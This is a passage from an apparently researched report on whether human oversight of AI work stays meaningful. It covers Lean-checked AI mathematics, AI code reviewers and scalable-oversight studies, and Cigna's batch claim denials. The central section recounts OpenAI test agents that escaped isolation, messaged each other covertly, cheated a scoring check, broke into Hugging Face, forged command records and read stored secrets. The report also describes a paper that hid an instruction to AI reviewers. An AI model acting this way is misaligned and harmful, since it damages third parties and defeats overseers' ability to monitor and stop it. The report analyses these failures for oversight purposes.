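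People may not choose the more instructive way of working when they are busy. The students in Balepur's experiment recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. An employer that wants its staff to keep their understanding would probably have to set aside time for it, for example by having them regularly do some work without AI or checking whether they can explain what they approve.

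### Years of delegation

None of these experiments shows what happens to a developer who delegates most of their coding for five years. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, and a person who learns little about a library in one session might pick it up over the following month. Failing to learn something new is also different from losing a skill built over a decade. The endoscopist study comes closer to measuring such a loss, but it covers only months.

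The long-term effect could be smaller than the experiments suggest. Developers may become better at judging when to trust an agent, and knowing a library's exact commands may matter less if they no longer write them. Forgetting those commands could still lower their scores on a quiz designed for people who code by hand. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt fast enough, because agents keep changing and an overseer must follow actions as they happen. Neither side has observed the same developers for long enough to settle this.

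It could also be larger. Thirteen of the 17 developers in the Microsoft interviews had at least seven years of programming experience, so they had learned to program before agents existed. Their shortcuts work partly because they can tell when a plan looks wrong or a test is missing. Someone who starts work in 2026 and delegates to agents from the first week may never develop that judgement, and their employer may not find out until the experienced developers have left.

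Researchers could study this by giving some developers regular work without AI, then testing them and a comparison group on unfamiliar faults every year. But few companies would want to keep staff from using tools that their competitors use, and the tools would change several times before the results were available.

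## Machine checks of AI work: proof checkers and AI reviewers

If people can't read everything that AI produces, machines might check it for them. This is the strongest reply to the claim that oversight becomes nominal, because a company can add checkers as easily as it adds agents. A program can verify a mathematical proof completely, but in most other work the checker is another AI model that makes mistakes of its own.

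### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, in fields from geometry to theoretical computer science. The manuscripts were largely the work of an unreleased internal model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the paper very roughly estimates costs $100 to $1,000.

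Mathematicians can't read new proofs nearly that fast. If one person needed five days for each manuscript, all 722 would take 3,610 days, or about 16 working years. Nobody knows all the fields well enough to do it, either. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven of them relevant and found that only one had a formal proof. Another mathematician found just going through the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

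### What a proof checker guarantees

Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The writer gives a statement and an argument for it, which Lean breaks into very small steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The writer can skip a step by typing "sorry" or by adding an unproved assumption, but anyone can use Lean to list these gaps.

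A proof that passes the kernel without gaps establishes the formal statement, unless the kernel has a bug. This holds regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether the author was trying to deceive anyone. The kernel also applies the same checks to the ten-thousandth step as to the first, with a consistency no human reviewer can match.

The kernel can't test whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Take the claim that a − b is never negative. This is false for integers, since 3 − 5 = −2. But if the author declares a and b as *natural numbers*, which start at zero, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 and accepts a proof of the claim. A valid 200-page proof can prove the wrong statement because of one such definition.

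A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which usually takes far less work than reading the proof. For example, one OpenAI result rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them before. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines. It uses the definition of the zeta function in mathlib, Lean's main library, so there is little room for a misleading definition. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

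According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, have a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on AI and mathematics, puts the share at about a third. If a specialist needed half an hour to check each formal statement, all 156 would take 78 hours, or about two working weeks. The other 58% would still need full reading. If the manuscripts are spread evenly among the results, that reading would take more than nine of the 16 working years.

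Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The nine-line example is also unusually easy to check. When a result concerns objects that mathlib doesn't contain, the model has to write new definitions, and a person has to check those too.

### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof can also be correct while the paper it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked OpenAI's Astra model to put into Lean a proof that

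p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof contained a deliberate error. It factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that passed. Anyone who took this as verification of the written proof would have been mistaken.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, the company had announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, together with a version in Lean. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

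None of this shows that OpenAI's theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who borrows the lemma from the paper because "the proof has been verified in Lean" is relying on a claim that Lean never checked.

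Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, including extremely ambiguous ones. A specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean file, but the result means that no program can do this reliably in every case.

Formal proofs written by AI may also teach readers less. Mathematicians normally prove an intermediate claim so that they can use it several times, which shortens the proof and helps people follow it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's formal projects and found that intermediate claims lengthened 40% of the proofs, compared with 13% in mathlib. This measures proof structure rather than readers' understanding, and a claim that lengthens a proof can still help a reader.

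Some mathematicians have also had trouble reading the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

### What mathematicians have confirmed and rejected

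OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

Accounts differ on who noticed the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a *Scientific American* report that outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

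The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, because most of the manuscripts have had few readers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version.

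Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. OpenAI's result on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. When Leech and colleagues wrote about it, nobody had confirmed either. Mathematicians also build on one another's work, but usually after others have had years to test it.

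The best evidence for machine checking comes from older theorems. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The result has about 13 million lines of code, which would take 150 days to read at one line a second without stopping. Quanta Magazine reports that experts concluded the translation had worked.

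Axiom Math, an AI start-up, has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. The company says that along the way it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, all of which human reviewers had missed. In cases like these, machines have made the proofs more reliable than people could have by reading them. The theorems were already famous, so mathematicians knew what the formal statements were supposed to mean and why they mattered.

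People still have to decide which new results are worth their attention. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns of "proof overload", in which results arrive faster than people can review and process them. He expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for, which would give them real influence over the subject's direction. But OpenAI made the first selection here, and it has published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

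OpenAI has also taken less responsibility for the larger release. Its earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, said that the company had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI described the 722 in the larger release as raw research data.

### Research without a formal check

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether an experiment answers the research question or whether the conclusion follows from the data.

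In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

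Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at research, but they do show that code can work even when the research is far from acceptable. A check on the code alone would have missed the problem. The judges were about as well qualified as anyone could be, since they had worked on the same questions. A laboratory with thousands of agents can't find two such people for every result. It would have to use less qualified reviewers, review only a few results or have another AI do the reviewing.

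### AI reviewers

Many software companies already use AI reviewers. At the customer-support company, automated review covered about 84% of pull requests. The evidence suggests that these reviewers are useful, but that relying on them alone would be a considerable risk.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a good result, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

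The figure measures what an AI reviewer adds to the company's existing checks. It doesn't show what would happen if the AI replaced human reviewers, because human reviewers also catch bugs that never cause an incident. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 faults, people catch 80, and the AI catches a third of the 20 they miss.

| Reviewers | Caught from the 80 that people find | Caught from the 20 that people miss | Faults that get through |
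|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| People and AI | 80 | 7 | 13 |
| AI only, finding 95% of what people find | 76 | 7 | 17 |
| AI only, finding 75% of what people find | 60 | 7 | 33 |

In this example, the AI has to find about 92% of the faults that people would have found just to match them. Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether its reviewer can do that, or how many false alarms it would have raised, each of which takes up an engineer's time.

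*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects that moved from human review to review with language models and then with agents. Projects generally reached decisions faster when agents took part, especially when an agent began the review or several agents joined in, but review quality did not consistently improve.

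Faster decisions of the same quality would still help a team with a long queue. But the study compares existing projects and doesn't randomly assign reviewers, so agents may have handled changes that were easier to decide on. The results give little support to the idea that adding more AI reviewers makes review more thorough.

AI reviewers can also be swayed by instructions placed in the work they review, a weakness that people mostly lack. Retraction Watch describes a biomechanics paper that contained an instruction to AI reviewers to give it a "balanced but ultimately good review", in tiny text the same colour as the graph around it. The publisher retracted the paper. A coding agent could leave a similar instruction in a comment or a file name, and a person who reads only the reviewer's verdict would not see it.

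Reviewers can also disagree. When Lee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about OpenAI's new mathematics, it called at least one of the high-profile results, produced by another OpenAI model, "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't follow the proof has no good way to tell which model was wrong, though a Lean proof with a short, clear statement would largely settle the matter.

### Different models, similar mistakes

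A company might try to improve its checks by using models from different developers. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Cotra's scenario raised the problem of copies that share weights, but experiments show that separately trained models often make similar mistakes too.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same design. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

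Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for this. Goel and colleagues do so in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), with a score of the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than expected and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

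Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore be most lenient towards code it would have written itself, where it is also most likely to miss the same errors as the author.

These experiments rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, which may exaggerate the problem. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Reviewing code is also different from answering a question, because a reviewer can run the program, which can fail a test even when both models think it is correct. The findings matter most where the reviewer has only its own judgement to go on.

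### Debate and weaker overseers

Scalable oversight researchers have looked for ways to get reliable answers from models with more knowledge than the people judging them. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. For example, one system might argue that a change to a billing program is safe, while the other argues that it can charge a customer twice and points to a line that repeats a payment after a lost connection. The judge then needs to understand only that line, not the whole program.

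Debate depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. After a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. These results are much more encouraging than those of the earlier experiment that Cotra knew of, in which dishonest debaters often won.

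The judges in this experiment lacked information that a debater could quote to them. A judge who can see everything but can't follow it has a harder problem. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with having a weaker model answer the questions directly. Debate helped when the judge lacked access to a text, but gave mixed results when the judge wasn't missing any text. A mathematician reading an unintelligible proof is closer to the second case, since they already have the whole proof.

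Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success changes as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rates both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. In an ordinary Elo game, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is the difference between the ratings. With a difference of 400 points, the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. An overseer may do better or worse than its general ability suggests, so the researchers estimated separate ratings for each kind of oversight.

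They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, if it passes, helps oversee an even stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, a game in which some players hide their identity, and 9.4% in a war game. They estimated a 10.0% success rate when the overseer had to find a malicious flaw that the stronger system had hidden in code. All four rates fell further as the gap grew.

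The estimates come from games against an opponent trying to win, so they don't apply directly to an honest agent that makes an ordinary mistake. They do show how errors add up in a chain. If each of five stages works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. Smaller gaps make each stage easier but require more stages.

Anthropic's agents have since closed 97% of the gap in a test of weak models supervising strong ones, but the method didn't transfer cleanly to larger models. Bodkin and colleagues add that no leading laboratory has documented using these scalable oversight protocols in production. The laboratories use AI monitors, but they haven't published comparable figures for how often a weaker monitor catches a stronger agent.

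### The person at the top of the chain

A person who supervises a chain of AI checkers may never see the work itself, only a verdict, a summary or a few disputes that the checkers couldn't settle. Whether this is effective oversight depends largely on what the person can find out without relying on the same models.

Someone who understands the formal statement of a theorem proved in Lean can know that it is true without following the proof, because the kernel doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Checks on software can sometimes come close to this. For the billing program, a person could write the rule "no order may lead to more than one payment" and require a formal proof that the code obeys it. They would then have effective oversight of double charges without reading the code, but no oversight of refunds sent to the wrong customers unless they also wrote a rule about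 that.

When the checkers are AI models, someone has to measure how often they fail, most directly by planting known faults in the work. If a company plants 300 faults at random and the checkers catch all of them, it can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. The result is little evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the models changed. Still, a supervisor with these figures knows much more about the checkers' reliability than one who sees only that they approved 99% of the work.

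The supervisor also needs to be free to say they aren't convinced. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof related to the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they would like to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. The committee therefore has real power over publication, though using it well may take a long time.

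The same day, OpenAI also announced a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems, and published a formal proof with it. Three computer scientists, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine the work. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they wrote an open letter stressing that their involvement did not certify the result. The day before, an independent advisory panel on AI and mathematics had recommended that companies stop choosing which experts see their results first, partly because this lets a company benefit from the experts' reputations.

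## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: how fast people noticed and what they could stop

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Investigators later dated many of the events to the minute, so the incident gives an unusually direct measure of how quickly people could notice, understand and stop what the agents were doing.

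Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July, including the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Most of what is known about OpenAI's response therefore comes from OpenAI.

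### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages.

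About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or nearly ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had worked out the answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

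Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's production system, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this behaviour in late May. An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.

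On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI let its security tests resume on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and then exploited a weakness that OpenAI had not known about.

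The response on 27 June is the clearest failure of oversight in the sequence, and the volume of AI output doesn't explain it. Two weeks before the attack, people had noticed the behaviour, understood much of it and been able to stop it. They apparently did not see how dangerous it could become, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms they had causal power but incomplete epistemic access. OpenAI says the significance of the messages between agents was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

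The way the company usually treated misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, may have contributed. SiliconANGLE quotes its explanation of how it handled a separate case, in which agents edited wikis: "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question." Staff who see such behaviour as a research finding have less reason to stop a test in the middle of the night.

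Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its own systems, yet it restarted the tests two days later. Warning signs look clearer in hindsight, and a laboratory that stopped work at every odd network alert would get little testing done, but a known takeover is more serious than an odd alert.

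### Who noticed the attack

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's production system |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
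| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and shut the agents out about two days after they first obtained confidential data. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents.

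OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. But Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might well have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

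The attack was already much smaller by the time Hugging Face cut the agents off. The 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues' analysis identified as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. As far as anyone has reported, no person decided to stop the agents.

### Monitoring, and the time it took to stop

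OpenAI had tools that watched for unusual network traffic and account activity. It also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research tests like this one.

OpenAI has since extended those monitors. It says the current version would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for. An alert alone also would not have been enough, since the people who received the 27 June alert decided to let the test continue.

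On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and took control of an underlying machine. Three minutes before responders began shutting the tests down, agents solved the challenge the test had actually set.

Under a new rule, OpenAI's most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to send its notifications within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If both steps had taken the full time on 19 July, the pause would have come at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

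The rule also means that responders who are unsure must stop a test unless they have evidence that it is safe to continue. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, so that a test does not continue just because a supervisor is missing or overloaded. The drawback is more false alarms that interrupt legitimate work, and staff could come to dismiss them by reflex.

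Stopping everything took longer than stopping the first tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving both the research model behind most of the attack and that model's close relatives. On 29 July, they shut down another version that they had overlooked.

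### How people read the record

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Reading the 63,000 ordinary messages for ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours. The transcripts were much longer, often many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person who read 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 72 years to read them all.

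The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves. The agents' analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the important findings. The investigators say they had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

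This caused errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the agent summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then said the first might have overstated how serious the episode was.

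GPT-5.6 Sol was also used in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, while the internal research model accounted for the rest. The investigators found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents in about 7% of the transcripts had made one command appear to be another. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

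They did run some checks that relied less on the model's judgement. For example, they took 100 random messages, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A check like this can show that a record is nearly complete, but it doesn't test whether a summary of that record is fair.

The investigation still shows how much people can learn with AI help. In six days, three people reconstructed who coordinated the attack, how the agents divided the work and why they joined, which they could not have done unaided in that time. But they did this weeks after the attack. Supervisors trying to intervene during the attack would have had to rely on AI summaries, with far less time to question them.

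### What people could undo

OpenAI and Hugging Face could reverse many of the changes to their systems. They revoked stolen credentials, and OpenAI deleted the agents' accounts and rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised. The malicious change the agents proposed to Hugging Face's code was closed without being merged, so it never became part of the product. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

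People could not undo the loss of confidentiality. Agents had copied private code and data and placed some of the data in public repositories, where others could have copied it before anyone took it down.

Late detection also made further damage easier. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key and the code for using it among leftover files, and used them to regain control. If OpenAI had discovered the theft the day it happened, it could have replaced the key before the later agents found it.

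OpenAI could at least withdraw the research model, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. Like Magma in Cotra's scenario, OpenAI could act on every copy at once, as long as it knew where they all were.

### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

The reported delay was much longer with an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

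| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to notifying the affected organisation | same day | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 9 days | 84 days |

The ranges reflect the lack of an exact date in August. The Medicare case seems to have been much less serious. El Urbano de San Carlos' *OpenAI notificó a más 100 organizaciones por fallas en sus agentes* reports that the Australian authorities saw little cause for alarm in the access to public health systems. That may partly explain the delay, since quiet access triggers fewer alerts than an attack by hundreds of agents. But for almost three months, OpenAI gave the government no warning that would have prompted it to check what the agent had seen or changed.

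OpenAI has been looking for other cases since July. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These cases vary widely in severity. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that the company is analysing about 50 petabytes of data, which could take months, and that Hugging Face remains the most severe case it has found.

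Affected organisations can also struggle to tell whose agents they are dealing with. In Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, the foundation that runs Wikipedia says that agents apparently operated by OpenAI made unauthorised edits and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May. The foundation published this in October and said the activity had been difficult to investigate and attribute. Hugging Face had the skill to detect an intrusion and shut it down within days, but many of the other organisations that agents reach will lack that skill.

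### Evidence that people can still stop the work

OpenAI's later decisions count against the claim that people have lost control of AI development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. These decisions were costly for a company facing close competition, and the agents did not prevent any of them.

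OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models after 11 days. OpenAI had used the pause to cut off internet access, repair weaknesses and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems.

OpenAI handled this restart more carefully than the one on 7 July, when it had repaired the weaknesses that agents had already used and they soon found another. This time, before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environment. They escaped from isolated machines, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors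 noticing.

A pause is a powerful but crude control. Managers can halt a training run without understanding what any of the agents did, so they may still be able to stop the work long after they can no longer judge it in detail. OpenAI paused training after someone noticed incidents, but a fault that nobody notices will not prompt a pause. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing products during the pauses, which is easier than switching off AI that other businesses rely on every day.

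Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

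## Insurance claims denied in batches, and what the law asks of a human reviewer

Human review became nominal in at least one large business before companies used AI agents. Doctors at Cigna, one of the biggest American health insurers, signed denials that simple software had selected. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

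### How the process worked

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it considered each one medically necessary. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. Cigna paid if they matched and otherwise sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employed to review claims. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

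Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. A doctor who used to work there put the time needed for a batch of 50 at about ten seconds.

A clerk with a printed copy of the list could have done the software's job, and the output was simple enough for a doctor to judge. Review failed because the process Cigna designed gave the doctor almost nothing to examine and no time to examine it.

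The design made financial sense. Previously, a nurse and a medical director looked at each claim before the company denied it, and their review could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a small claim was cheaper than reviewing it properly, which protected patients until the company introduced PxDx.

In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a full review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save.

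### Checking the figures

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 40 hours of work at that speed. Two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 in two months, so these three probably signed most of the 300,000.

Cigna allowed far more time for prior authorisations, which are requests to approve care in advance. A later ProPublica investigation found that the company's early-2022 dashboards listed four minutes for each one. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months.

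The figures come from internal company documents, and no court has yet tested them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate but offers no other number. Even an average ten times as long would give a doctor only 12 seconds, too little time to read a patient's records.

### Cigna's reply

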